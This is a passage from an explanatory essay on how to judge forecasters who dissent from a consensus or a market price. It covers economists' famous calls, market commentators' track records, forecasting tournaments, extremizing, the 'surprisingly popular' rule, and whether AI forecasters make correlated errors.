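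Repeated errors in one direction are more useful because they suggest which way to adjust the forecast. A reader often doesn't have to wait for the outcome, since a series of upward revisions already shows that the earlier forecasts were too low. The table applies Coibion and Gorodnichenko's slope of 1.2 to five of the Philadelphia Fed panel's revisions. The results are rough, especially for growth, because the slope comes from inflation forecasts.

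| Forecast and survey date | Previous median | New median | Extrapolated forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation in 2021, May 2021 | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.0% | about 7% |
| Inflation in 2022, November 2021 | 2.4% | 2.7% | 3.1% | about 7% |
| Inflation in 2022, February 2022 | 2.7% | 3.8% | 5.1% | about 7% |
| Inflation in 2023, November 2022 | 3.2% | 3.4% | 3.6% | about 3.2% |
| Growth in 2023, November 2022 | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | about 2.5% |

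Extrapolation improved the first three forecasts, but it would have raised the second by only 0.4 points, and the panel was more than four points too low. A reader would have had to learn that inflation would reach 7% from someone with a specific argument, not from the panel's revisions. Extrapolation made the last two forecasts worse. After underestimating inflation for two years, the panel was nearly right about 2023, and a dissenter who assumed it was still too low would have done worse than the panel.

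2023 growth is a clearer case of a false alarm. In February 2022 the panel forecast 2.7%, close to the outcome. Its forecasts then became less accurate as it responded to the news, and anyone who thought it was responding too slowly would have done even worse.

Over long periods, consensus errors in opposite directions tend to offset each other. *The track record of survey-based macroeconomic forecasting* concludes from the older literature that consensus forecasts for the United States are not notably biased, although this may be less true of less well-understood economies. A dissenter who notices that the panel has been too low for several quarters therefore has some reason to forecast above it, but should expect the advantage to disappear, often without warning. An explanation of why the panel is wrong can help the dissenter judge when that has happened. For example, Hatzius's argument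 about job openings implied that vacancies would fall while unemployment stayed low, which readers could check each month, long before the year's growth figures came out.

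## Judging forecasters by one famous call, and betting against a market price

When nearly everyone misses an extreme outcome, the few who predicted it become famous, and people ask them what will happen next. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that a correct forecast of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, as NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains. People who overreact to a single signal predict them often, so they are overrepresented among those who correctly predict one.

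### Who foresees a boom

Suppose growth varies around a consensus of 2% with a standard deviation of one point. Each of 100 economists has private evidence about growth, but its errors have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so it deserves a weight of only 25%. Eighty careful economists give it that weight, while the other 20 overreact and take it at face value. Growth turns out to be 4%.

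If we credit anyone who forecast growth of at least 3.5% with foreseeing the boom, about 12 of the 20 overreactors qualify, but only about one of the 80 careful economists does. A careful economist would have needed evidence pointing to 8% growth to forecast 3.5%. The careful economists are still much better forecasters, with a typical error half as large as the overreactors'.

The example leaves out people who really know more. We could add five economists whose evidence has errors of only half a point and deserves a weight of 80%.

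| | Overreactors (20) | Careful (80) | Well informed (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error over all years, in points | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Chance of having forecast at least 3.5% when growth is 4% | 61% | 1% | 60% |
| Share of all years in which they forecast at least 3.5% | 23% | 0.1% | 5% |

Sixteen people now foresee the boom, and three of them are well informed. A successful call raises the chance that someone is well informed from 5% to 19%, but the chance that they are an overreactor is 76%. A second successful call would hardly help to distinguish the two groups, because both foresee booms about equally often. They differ in how often they forecast booms in other years. If someone who called this boom made no similar forecast in ten other years, the chance that they are well informed rises to about one half.

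Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, goes further and says that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all. That is too strong as a general rule, because whether they do depends on how many well-informed people there are and how much better their evidence is than everyone else's.

### The Wall Street Journal forecasters

Denrell and Fang tested the argument on forecasts of interest rates and inflation that the Wall Street Journal collected from economists between mid-2002 and mid-2005. For outcomes more than 20% above or below the average forecast, they measured how often each economist's own forecast had also been that far from the average. Daily Speculations, a blog about markets, reports a correlation of 0.53 between this measure and the economists' average errors, so those who called more of the extremes tended to be less accurate overall.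 The economist with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst overall record. Denrell reports that this economist's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

Denrell and Fang also ran two laboratory experiments. Denrell reports that people whose wild predictions came true were remembered for those successes but were, on average, the worst predictors. Warwick Business School adds that participants who made wild predictions tended to be more tolerant of risk and less conformist. The prospect of television appearances and clients can't explain boldness in a laboratory, but it might explain some of it among the Journal's economists. Denrell chose that panel because he thought its members had no such incentives, whereas Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, studied it because its members might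 have them.

The writer at Daily Speculations objects that three years is very little data, and that the correlation is partly automatic because people who make many extreme forecasts will have large average errors. The second objection restates Denrell and Fang's argument that correct calls of extreme outcomes identify people who make many extreme forecasts. The first is more serious because the panel's members were all forecasting the same few outcomes, and interest rates move slowly, so the study contains far fewer independent tests than forecasts.

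The 20% threshold is also a poor measure of dissent. Short-term US interest rates were around 1% in 2003, so a forecast a quarter of a point from the average could count as extreme even if the panel's forecasts varied by more than that.

Denrell's best-known example is even weaker. Sung Won Sohn was one of the few to forecast high inflation in the last period of the data, and he credited a visit to a California jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. Denrell points out that Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two preceding periods. But the Philadelphia Fed's panel shows that individual economists' ranks vary almost at random from one survey to the next, so two bad ranks are about as poor a guide to a forecaster's skill as one good rank.

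Success may also make people worse forecasters. *Does Past Success Lead Analysts to Become Overconfident?* found that stock analysts who had been more accurate than the median for four quarters were then less accurate, and further from the consensus, in their next forecast. This suggests some began to trust their own judgment too much. A famous forecaster's next dissent may therefore deserve less weight than the one that made them famous.

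### Scoring only the disasters

Journalists and the public usually examine forecasts after something has gone badly wrong. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) shows that this rewards people who always predict disaster. Its simulation compared three forecasters on 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. One forecaster knew the predictable part exactly, one always forecast the long-run average, and one, the "extremist", knew the predictable part but always added 2.5 to it.

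| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes. This happens because extreme outcomes are mostly due to luck. When the outcome is 2, the predictable part averages only 0.67, so the first forecaster, whose forecasts are the best possible with the information available, is about 1.33 too low. The extremist's forecast averages 3.17, about 1.17 too high. Anyone who looked only at the extreme cases would therefore prefer the extremist.

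Forecasters can be prosecuted over a single missed disaster. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and a government official in 2012 of failing to warn the public, although the scientists were later acquitted. If courts punish missed disasters and ignore false alarms, scientists have good reason to warn of every tremor.

The remedy is to select cases by what people forecast, for example by counting how many of the crashes someone predicted actually happened. For probability forecasts, Lerch and colleagues recommend scoring rules that give extra weight to extreme values but still use all the cases. A simple version would be to ask forecasters every January for the chance that shares will fall by more than 20% that year, and average their Brier scores, where lower is better, over all years. If such falls happen in one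 year out of ten, someone who always says 90% scores 0.73 and someone who always says 10% scores 0.09. In the crash years alone, the first scores 0.01 and the second 0.81.

The same bias affects criticism of the consensus. In *Do Financial Gurus Produce Reliable Forecasts?*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues cite the columnist Nir Kaissar's analysis of Wall Street strategists' forecasts from 1999 to 2016. The strategists' average forecast for the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, was too high by an average of 26% in 2000 to 2002 and by 64% in 2008. Kaissar concluded that the forecasts were least useful when they mattered most. But the market fell sharply in those years, so judging strategists by them is as unfair as judging economists only by recessions. The errors do show how much someone could have gained by knowing when to disagree.

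### The full records of market commentators

For *Guru Grades*, the research firm CXO Advisory graded 6,582 public forecasts of the US stock market, made by 68 commentators between 1998 and 2012. It allowed for the market's usual growth. Shares normally rise by about 4% in six months, so a commentator who was bullish about the next six months was marked wrong if shares rose by only 1%. On this measure, guessing should be right about half the time, and the average commentator was right 47% of the time.

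Bailey and colleagues regraded the same data, counting 6,627 forecasts and giving more weight to those that were specific or looked further ahead. About 48% of the forecasts were correct, even with neutral ones counted as correct. *Evaluation and Ranking of Market Forecasters* (Salehipour, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports that two-thirds of the commentators scored below 50% and that most were not distinguishable from chance. John Buckingham had the highest weighted score, 79%, from only 17 forecasts, and Robert Prechter had the lowest, 17%, from 24. Small samples produce the most extreme scores, good and bad, even when everyone is guessing.

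CXO Advisory has also graded predictions since 2022. Of the 1,222 it had counted by 2 December 2026, 42% were right. Predicting on each of the same dates that shares would rise would have been right 62% of the time. Of the 21 commentators with enough predictions for a grade, only Ed Yardeni did better than that. He was right 36 times out of 51, about four more than always predicting a rise would suggest, and the best of 21 people could easily be that far ahead by luck.

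Fund manager John Hussman's record shows how poorly one famous call predicts the accuracy of later ones. He correctly called the crash of 2000, as Fortune (2024) reported. CXO Advisory counted 41 of his predictions since 2022, of which only one was bullish and seven (17%) were right.

This is a bad record, but it mostly reflects his permanent pessimism in a rising market. By the same grading rules, bearish predictions as a group would have been right 23% of the time. Eight of the graded commentators, including Hussman, were bullish in fewer than a quarter of their predictions. Together they were right 94 times out of 366, or 26%, compared with 50% for the other 13. Always being bearish would have done nearly as well, so their analysis seems to have added little.

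A forecaster's grade also depends heavily on the period it covers. Jeremy Grantham, another well-known pessimist, was right 44% of the time in CXO Advisory's first study, which included the crash of 2008, but only 19% of the time since 2022. A permanent bear looks more accurate over a period that begins just before a crash than over one that covers only a boom.

CXO Advisory lists other weaknesses. Commentators often repeat a forecast before the previous one has come due, so 41 predictions may amount to far fewer independent ones. The media may start quoting people after a dramatic success. And every forecast counts equally, although some would have made or lost much more money than others.

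### Being wrong most of the time and still making money

Anyone can trade at a market price, so a forecaster who disagrees with it can try to profit, which they can't do with a survey average. The profit depends on how often they are right and how much they win or lose on each trade.

Take a contract that costs 10 cents and pays a dollar if shares crash this year. A buyer gains 90 cents if there is a crash and loses 10 cents if there isn't. In general, a bet breaks even when

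probability of winning = loss if wrong / (gain if right + loss if wrong)

Someone who buys a $1 contract for 10 cents risks 10 cents to win 90. They break even if the chance of winning is 10/(90 + 10), or 10%, which is the same as the price. If the true chance is 15%, someone who buys 20 such contracts on separate occasions pays $2 and can expect to receive $3. On average, they lose 17 of the 20 bets but make a 50% profit, at the expense of sellers who are right 85% of the time.

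By this formula, Hussman would have broken even with 17% accuracy if his correct predictions had gained nearly five times as much, on average, as his wrong ones lost. We can't determine from CXO Advisory's grades whether they did. But the S&P 500 rose by about 53% between the end of 2021 and late November 2026, so an investor who stayed out of the market would have missed that gain.

A forecast that sounds absurd may not be a terrible bet. In July 2013, with the Dow Jones index at about 15,500, the economist Terry Burnham predicted that it would fall to 5,000 before it reached 20,000. Someone who bet on this by selling at 15,500 would have gained 10,500 points if Burnham was right and lost 4,500 if he was wrong, so the bet would have broken even at a 30% chance of success. If the index had been equally likely to drift up or down, it would also have had a 30% chance of reaching 5,000 first.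 But shares tend to rise over time, so the true chance was lower and the bet was a bad one. Bailey and colleagues note that the Dow passed 20,000 in January 2017 without having fallen below 14,700 in between.

Even a favourable bet can ruin someone who stakes too much on it. With a 15% chance of winning, there is a 20% chance of losing the first ten bets in a row. If p is the true chance and c is the price, the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run is

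(p − c) / (1 − c)

of the trader's wealth, or about 5.6% in this example. Someone who staked 20% each time would probably lose most of their money eventually, although every bet was favourable. A contrarian therefore has to know how far to trust their own probability, and also has to survive until it pays off.

A market price is also hard to beat. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper which found that prices on Kalshi, a prediction market, were as accurate as Wall Street's forecasts of economic data and interest rates. The outcome traders considered most likely was correct for every Federal Reserve decision from 2022 to mid-2025. That doesn't mean the prices were perfect, because a favourite that trades at 80 cents and always wins is underpriced.

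Prices can also differ from probabilities because people will pay extra for something that pays out in a crash, just as they pay more for fire insurance than fires cost them on average. If a crash has a 12% chance and a contract that pays $1 in a crash costs 14 cents, a dissenter who buys it because they correctly believe the risk is above 10% still loses money on average. Similarly, stock investors expect a higher return for bearing the risk of a crash, and anyone who stays out of the market gives up that return every year.

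### Funds that trade against the crowd

Professional investors who avoid following the crowd seem to do better than those who follow it. Jiang and Verardo (2018), in *Does Herding Behavior Reveal Skill?*, measured how strongly American share funds tended to copy trades that other institutions had already made. Funds that traded against the herd outperformed those that followed it by more than 2% a year. The sample included more than 2,255 funds, according to Alpha Architect's 2019 summary of the same title, and an earlier version of the study covered 1990 to 2009 (Jiang and Verardo, 2013).

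This looks like the opposite of the result for economists, among whom habitual dissenters were less accurate. One reason is that a fund that copies earlier trades may buy after other institutions have already pushed up the price, while an economist who copies the consensus has no such disadvantage. Jiang and Verardo also defined the crowd differently, measuring herding against institutions' past trades, so a fund that responded to newer information could look contrarian simply because it was early. They found that the anti-herding funds could anticipate what the crowd would do next.

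Jiang and Verardo attribute the gap to skill. The anti-herding funds also chose better among shares that institutions were not trading heavily, where the crowd's temporary effect on prices is less likely to explain the results. The gap persisted over time and was wider when skill was more valuable. But the study compares one group of funds with another, so it doesn't show that the anti-herding funds beat a cheap index fund after fees.

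An investor would also find it hard to use the result to judge one manager. If luck typically moves a fund's yearly return 6 points above or below its rivals', an advantage of 2 points a year would take about 36 years to reach twice its standard error. Averaging over thousands of funds makes the pattern visible much sooner.

### Calls of an AI bubble

Whether a warning of a bubble in AI shares looks right depends heavily on the date, the index and the length of the forecast. *If the AI Stock Crash Is Just Beginning* (Liverance, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, had fallen 17% from its record by late November 2026. It stood at about 26,770, and the S&P 500 at about 7,310. The table compares that S&P 500 level with the index's levels on the days of two prominent bearish calls.

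| Call | S&P 500 on the day | Change by late November 2026 | Further fall needed to return to that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Hussman, 28 February 2024 | about 5,070 | +44% | 31% |
| Michael Burry, 3 November 2025 | about 6,850 | +7% | 6% |

Hussman warned that investors' fear of missing out would lead to more than a decade of dismal returns. His warning was about the whole market, not just AI, and it can't be fully judged before 2034. So far it has been expensive to follow. Even if shares fell by another 30%, an investor who ignored him in 2024 would still be slightly ahead, before counting dividends.

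Burry, who became famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, disclosed in November 2025 that his fund held options that would gain if shares in the AI companies Nvidia and Palantir fell. The Nasdaq-100 was then at about 25,970. It rose to roughly 32,000 before the sell-off, and even afterwards was about 3% higher than on the day of the disclosure. Burry's own profit or loss can't be worked out from the index, because it depended on the share prices of two companies and on when he sold the options or they expired. But someone who sold a Nasdaq-100 fund on reading the news would not have gained from selling a year later, despite being right that a large fall was coming.

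Later warnings did better. In mid-September 2026, CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* reported that some Wall Street analysts thought the AI stock boom was ending. By late November they were right about the Nasdaq-100, unless it was already more than 17% below its eventual record when they spoke. The same opinion would have sounded bolder in early 2024, but it was much more useful in September 2026.

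The opinion was also less contrarian after the fall. On 25 November, BNN Bloomberg's *Market Outlook* (2026) reported that people were comparing the sell-off with the dot-com crash. Anyone who first predicted a bubble at that point added little to what prices already reflected. The market then recovered a little, and by 2 December the S&P 500 was above 7,400, according to *Wall Street's AI Wunderkind Lost 67% in One Month* (Duprey, 2026).

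Duprey's article is about a forecaster on the other side, the AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, who lost 67% in a month and then published a 167-page letter that was still bullish on AI. One terrible month tests his forecasts about AI no better than one famous success would. But his loss was far larger than the fall in the Nasdaq-100, which suggests he had borrowed heavily or concentrated on shares that fell much further. Even if his view of AI proves correct, he would have to triple what remains to recover the loss.

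## Forecasting tournaments, and ways to find a minority that knows more

A forecasting tournament scores every dissenting forecast, including those that turn out wrong. The organisers write a question with exact rules for settling it, such as whether Greenland will announce a date for an independence referendum before 1 July 2025. Participants give their probabilities before a deadline, and the organisers score the forecasts once they know the answer. A contrarian who keeps giving unlikely events a 30% chance therefore builds a record of misses as well as hits, and anyone can compare it with the crowd's record on the same questions.

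### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began scoring political experts in the 1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) recounts that he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, on subjects from the stability of multi-ethnic states to the growth of emerging markets. Tetlock called experts who explained most events with one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many ideas "foxes". The hedgehogs gave more extreme probabilities and were less accurate. They did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialities, where they presumably found it easiest to explain away evidence against their idea.

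Hedgehogs aren't always contrarians, since a whole panel of them can rely on the same economic model and agree with one another. But a forecaster who dissents because of one big idea will usually dissent many times for the same reason, so a long list of dissents, like Steven Major's on bond yields, may test only one belief.

*Long range subjective probability* (2016) rejects the common summary of Tetlock's study, that experts forecast no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. It also rejects the claim that the study showed forecasting to be futile beyond three or five years. Accuracy fell for both specialists and generalists as events got further away, but most of the questions had answers by 2003. A few supplementary questions looked 25, 50 or 100 years ahead.

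### How often individuals beat the crowd

Tetlock later helped to lead the Good Judgment Project, which won a much larger contest. IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran the contest from 2011 to 2015, and five teams and a control group answered hundreds of mostly geopolitical questions (Kokotajlo, 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). *Forecasting Tournaments* lists four ways the project beat the simple average of the crowd: it trained people to avoid common biases, rewarded careful thinking in teams and prediction markets, put the best performers together in elite teams, and improved the formulas for combining forecasts.

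The project's best-known results compare groups and methods, so they don't show what share of individuals beat the crowd. Rankings on the forecasting website Metaculus give a clearer indication. The site combines its users' forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones, and ranks this median as if it were another user. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the median has been in the site's top ten in every two-year period since 2016, so at most nine users can have beaten it in any of those periods. The median has an advantage over individuals because scores cover a question's whole lifetime, and the median keeps changing as new forecasts come in, while an individual may forget to update.

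Market prices are similarly hard to beat. On ForecastBench, a test of AI systems that also includes human superforecasters, 442 of 527 forecasters (84%) did worse than the market price they had seen, and none demonstrably did better, according to *The copier line*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the median forecast in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. If individual accuracy were normally distributed, the median would also have beaten about 84% of participants.

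A high rank in a tournament is much less impressive if most entrants hardly took part. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, one AI program came 33rd out of 1,130 people, in the top 3%. But *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that it was also 33rd among the 54 people who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle.

### Small groups with good records

The most direct way to give a minority more weight is to choose forecasters by their track record and ignore everyone else. Ten good forecasters who disagree with 264 mediocre ones hardly affect the median of all 274, but a reader who has identified the ten can use their median instead.

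Each year the Good Judgment Project identified the top 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters. If they had just been lucky, their results should have fallen back towards the average the following year. Instead, they became more accurate, according to the project's researchers, although working in elite teams may have helped.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022) traces the popular claim that superforecasters were 30% better than American intelligence analysts with access to classified information to a study of the project's best method of combining forecasts. The method drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters, whom the study did not test separately. It gave more weight to people who had been accurate, knew the subject or had done well on psychological tests, and then made the combined probability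 more extreme. The plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts, so the win depended on how the project combined the forecasts.

The contest was also uneven. The analysts traded in a prediction market with few participants, and when the project's forecasters used a market too, they did about as well as the analysts. In the project's own experiments, the best polls with the best formulas matched or beat prediction markets, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. The researchers picked the best formula after seeing the results, although several others were within 2% of it. The analysts may well have been forecasting outside their specialties, with an expert on the Horn of Africa betting on the rouble, for example. When technicalities and colleagues looked for studies comparing a crowd of skilled forecasters with a crowd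 of domain experts, they found only one, unpublished, in which the forecasters were about 3% better.

Tournaments between AI programs give a cleaner test of selection. Metaculus runs such a tournament three times a year and also asks ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, to answer some of the same questions. In spring 2026 it ranked 173 programs, or bots, on the questions the professionals were not answering. It then compared the median forecast of the top ten bots with the professionals' median on 99 other questions. Because Metaculus chose the ten bots on one set of questions and tested them on another, luck in the selection could not inflate the result.

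The score for each yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. Zero means the two sides did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. In spring the ten-bot team averaged −1.25, and the best bot alone −4.51. Teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, but adding more lowered the score until the team reached about 50 bots.

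The same pattern was stronger in summer 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the top ten bots scored −0.26, statistically indistinguishable from the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. If all the questions had been yes-or-no, these scores would mean that the full team typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 11% lower than the professionals did, and the top ten about 0.3% lower.

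Adding 264 forecasters could do so much harm because their errors were correlated, so averaging cancelled less of the error than it usually does. Suppose ten forecasters have a typical error of 1, and the other 264 have a typical error of 1.5.

| Correlation between any two forecasters' errors | Typical error of the best ten's average | Typical error of everyone's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
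| 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.24 |

When errors are independent, the weak forecasters make the average much more accurate because there are so many of them. When the correlation is 0.7, their errors are mostly in the same direction and outweigh the better forecasts. The summer result looks like the second row, although Metaculus uses medians instead of averages for most questions.

The win rate was misleading in the spring tournament too. The professionals beat the ten-bot team on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the average scores were nearly equal.

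Selecting forecasters by their records works better in tournaments than among economists because the records are much longer. A bot can answer more than 200 questions in four months. A record of that length can rule out weak forecasters but can't identify the best one. Metaculus could not tell which of the top ten bots was best, because their scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9 points and the margins of error were about four points either way.

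It is easy to pick the wrong people from shorter records, so Huang and colleagues designed a statistical test that keeps the simple average unless the records are long enough to justify an alternative. In simulations with little data, the test made fewer mistakes than the common method of holding back part of the record to check the choice.

A good record also may not carry over to a new kind of question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that the best human and AI forecasters do very well on ordinary questions, but both have underestimated the speed of AI progress.

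### Pushing the average away from 50%

If several forecasters each know something different, the average of their probabilities will be too cautious. Suppose an event has a 50% chance before anyone looks into it. Three forecasters each find a separate piece of evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if the event will happen as if it won't. Each correctly estimates 67%, so their average is also 67%. But someone with all three pieces would put the odds at 2 × 2 × 2 to 1, or 89%.

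Extremizing corrects for this by moving the average probability, p, further from 50%:

extremized probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

This is the same as raising the odds to the power a, so a = 1 changes nothing. If five forecasters say 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80%, their average is 70%. With a = 2, the odds rise from 7:3 to 49:9, or 84%, which is more extreme than any of the individual forecasts.

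The right value of a depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. In the example with three pieces of evidence, it is 3. If all three forecasters had read the same report and nothing else, 67% would already be right and a should be 1. If they had all read that report and each also had one private piece of evidence, each would say 80%, the full evidence would justify 94%, and a should be 2. A team whose members share what they know therefore needs less extremizing than a crowd of strangers.

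Extremizing pushes the average forecast further from 50%, so it helps only dissenters who are on the same side of 50% as the average but more confident. If the average is 70%, someone who says 84% may look overconfident but be closer to what the group's combined evidence supports. The adjustment moves the forecast further away from someone who says 40%, so it can't help when a minority is right and the majority is on the wrong side of 50%.

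Extremizing can also make a forecast much worse when the event was initially unlikely. Suppose the initial chance was 10% instead of 50%, and the three forecasters find the same evidence as before. Each now says 18%. All the evidence together justifies 47%, but extremizing the average with a = 3 gives about 1%. The formula pushed the average down because it was below 50%, even though every forecaster had found a reason to raise it. Pushing the average away from the initial probability instead of from 50% fixes this. The problem matters in real tournaments because about 70% of Metaculus questions resolve no, so a crowd forecast of 40% may well mean that people have found evidence for the event.

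Extremizing can also make a well-calibrated forecast worse. In the earlier example, going from 70% to 84% improves the average Brier score only if such events happen more than 77% of the time, the midpoint of the two forecasts. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* examined about a million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. It found that the forecasts generally matched how often events happened across 12 subject areas, though some highly consequential areas showed a systematic bias, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). In most of those areas, extremizing would probably make the forecasts worse.

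The Good Judgment Project chose its value of a from past results. That is safer than guessing, but a value that suited one crowd may not suit another. Bot makers in the spring Metaculus tournament disagreed about whether extremizing helped them. Extremizing can also make a wrong forecast worse. With a = 2, an average of 95% becomes 99.7%, so if the event doesn't happen, the forecast has given the actual outcome a probability of 0.3% instead of 5%.

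### Answers that are more popular than people expect

When most people are wrong, a vote can't identify the few who are right. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people both for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is much larger and better known, so most people say yes. Suppose 65% say yes and 35% say no, and everyone also predicts what share will say no. Those who said yes can't think of a reason to disagree, and on average they predict 18%. Those who know about Harrisburg also know that many people don't, and they predict 38%. The average prediction is

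0.65 × 18% + 0.35 × 38% = 25%

The actual share, 35%, is larger than the predicted 25%, so "no" is surprisingly popular and the rule correctly chooses it.

Confidence would not have helped here, because people on both sides were about equally sure of their answers. Prelec and colleagues prove that no method based only on votes and confidence can always work, even if everyone reasons perfectly. They describe two questions on which two-thirds of people say yes with 67% confidence and one-third say no with 83% confidence. The right answer is no on the first question and yes on the second. If the other answer had been right, 95% of people would have said yes on the first question and only 17% on the second. People's predictions of the yes vote on the first question therefore fall between 67% and 95%, so the actual share of 67% is lower than predicted. On the second question they fall between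 17% and 67%, so the same share is higher than predicted.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but 14% for general knowledge, where people usually predicted a fairly even split, so the rule's answer was less likely to differ from the majority's.

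The art study shows how a majority vote can be less accurate than a typical voter. For a work worth $100,000, a typical professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and leaned towards a low price, so the vote in effect counted this shared knowledge once per person. The rule corrected for this by accepting a high price when about 25% of them voted for it.

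Questions about capitals and prices already have answers, so Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) tested the rule on events that had not happened yet, such as upcoming games, in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* The table shows the share of predictions that were correct and, for comparison, the share for FiveThirtyEight, a website that used statistical models.

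| Events | Group | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 American football games | All students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| Same games | Top fifth on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 American elections in 2018 | Everyone | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| Same elections | Self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% | 86.4% |
| Same elections | High scorers on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
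| 465 basketball games | Mostly fans and bettors | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The rule did slightly better than a majority vote among people who had shown they knew the subject, but worse among all the students and among self-described experts. All the differences are small. Among high scorers on elections, the rule got three or four more races right out of 110. Rutchick and colleagues summarise an earlier football test by Lee and colleagues, in which a majority vote beat the rule even among people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable.

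These tests can't rule out a modest benefit. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues where the rule was better than a majority vote, a study with 50 questions and 30 people would have shown a statistically significant advantage only 40% of the time. But there is good reason to expect less from the rule on forecasts, because a minority that backs the weaker football team usually has no decisive fact that the others lack, unlike people who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. Prelec and colleagues say that the rule finds the answer best supported by the available evidence, and that evidence may be misleading.

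The rule also works only if the majority underestimates how many people hold the minority view. If a newspaper has just reported that 35% of economists expect a recession, economists will predict 35%, and neither answer will be more popular than predicted. The rule can even reject a minority's answer because the minority overestimates its own support. If 10% of people expect a crash and the average prediction is that 15% will, the rule picks the majority's answer. People who know how the rule works could cheat by predicting a low share for the answer they favour. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying people partly for accurate predictions of the vote.

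The rule is also limited because it picks an answer without giving a probability. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that forecasters normally state probabilities. The same review describes a more recent idea, full accuracy scoring, which rates forecasters by their accuracy on settled questions and by methods related to Prelec's on unsettled ones. It may help identify skilled forecasters on long-range questions, where building a record from outcomes would take decades.

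### Whether AI forecasters make the same mistakes

AI programs now forecast well enough to belong in a crowd of top forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best systems were probably level with superforecasters on its test. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup in August.

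A crowd of AI programs can be large and cheap, but it may contain few independent opinions, partly because of copying. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that top-ranked AI systems may be repackaging market prices, and cites a correlation of 0.994 for an older model, GPT-4.5. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the objection is reasonable, since a program that repeats the market price will score as well as the market without adding any information.

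Models from different companies also tend to make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 settled Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, without letting them search for news. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and it stayed about the same after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people and concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

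That conclusion is too strong, because errors on yes-or-no questions are highly correlated even when forecasters have independent evidence. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and two forecasters each have a separate clue that points the right way two times out of three. Each says 67% or 33%, depending on the clue. Their errors have a correlation of 0.89 because both forecasts are measured against the same outcome. The figure of 0.77 would be convincing only if compared with a figure for people, measured in the same way on the same questions. Spiro did find that all three models shared an error, overestimating how often the answer would be yes.

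A better test is whether adding a model improves the combined forecast. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, using 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament and five models with the same research tools. They tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one model. The best combination had two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

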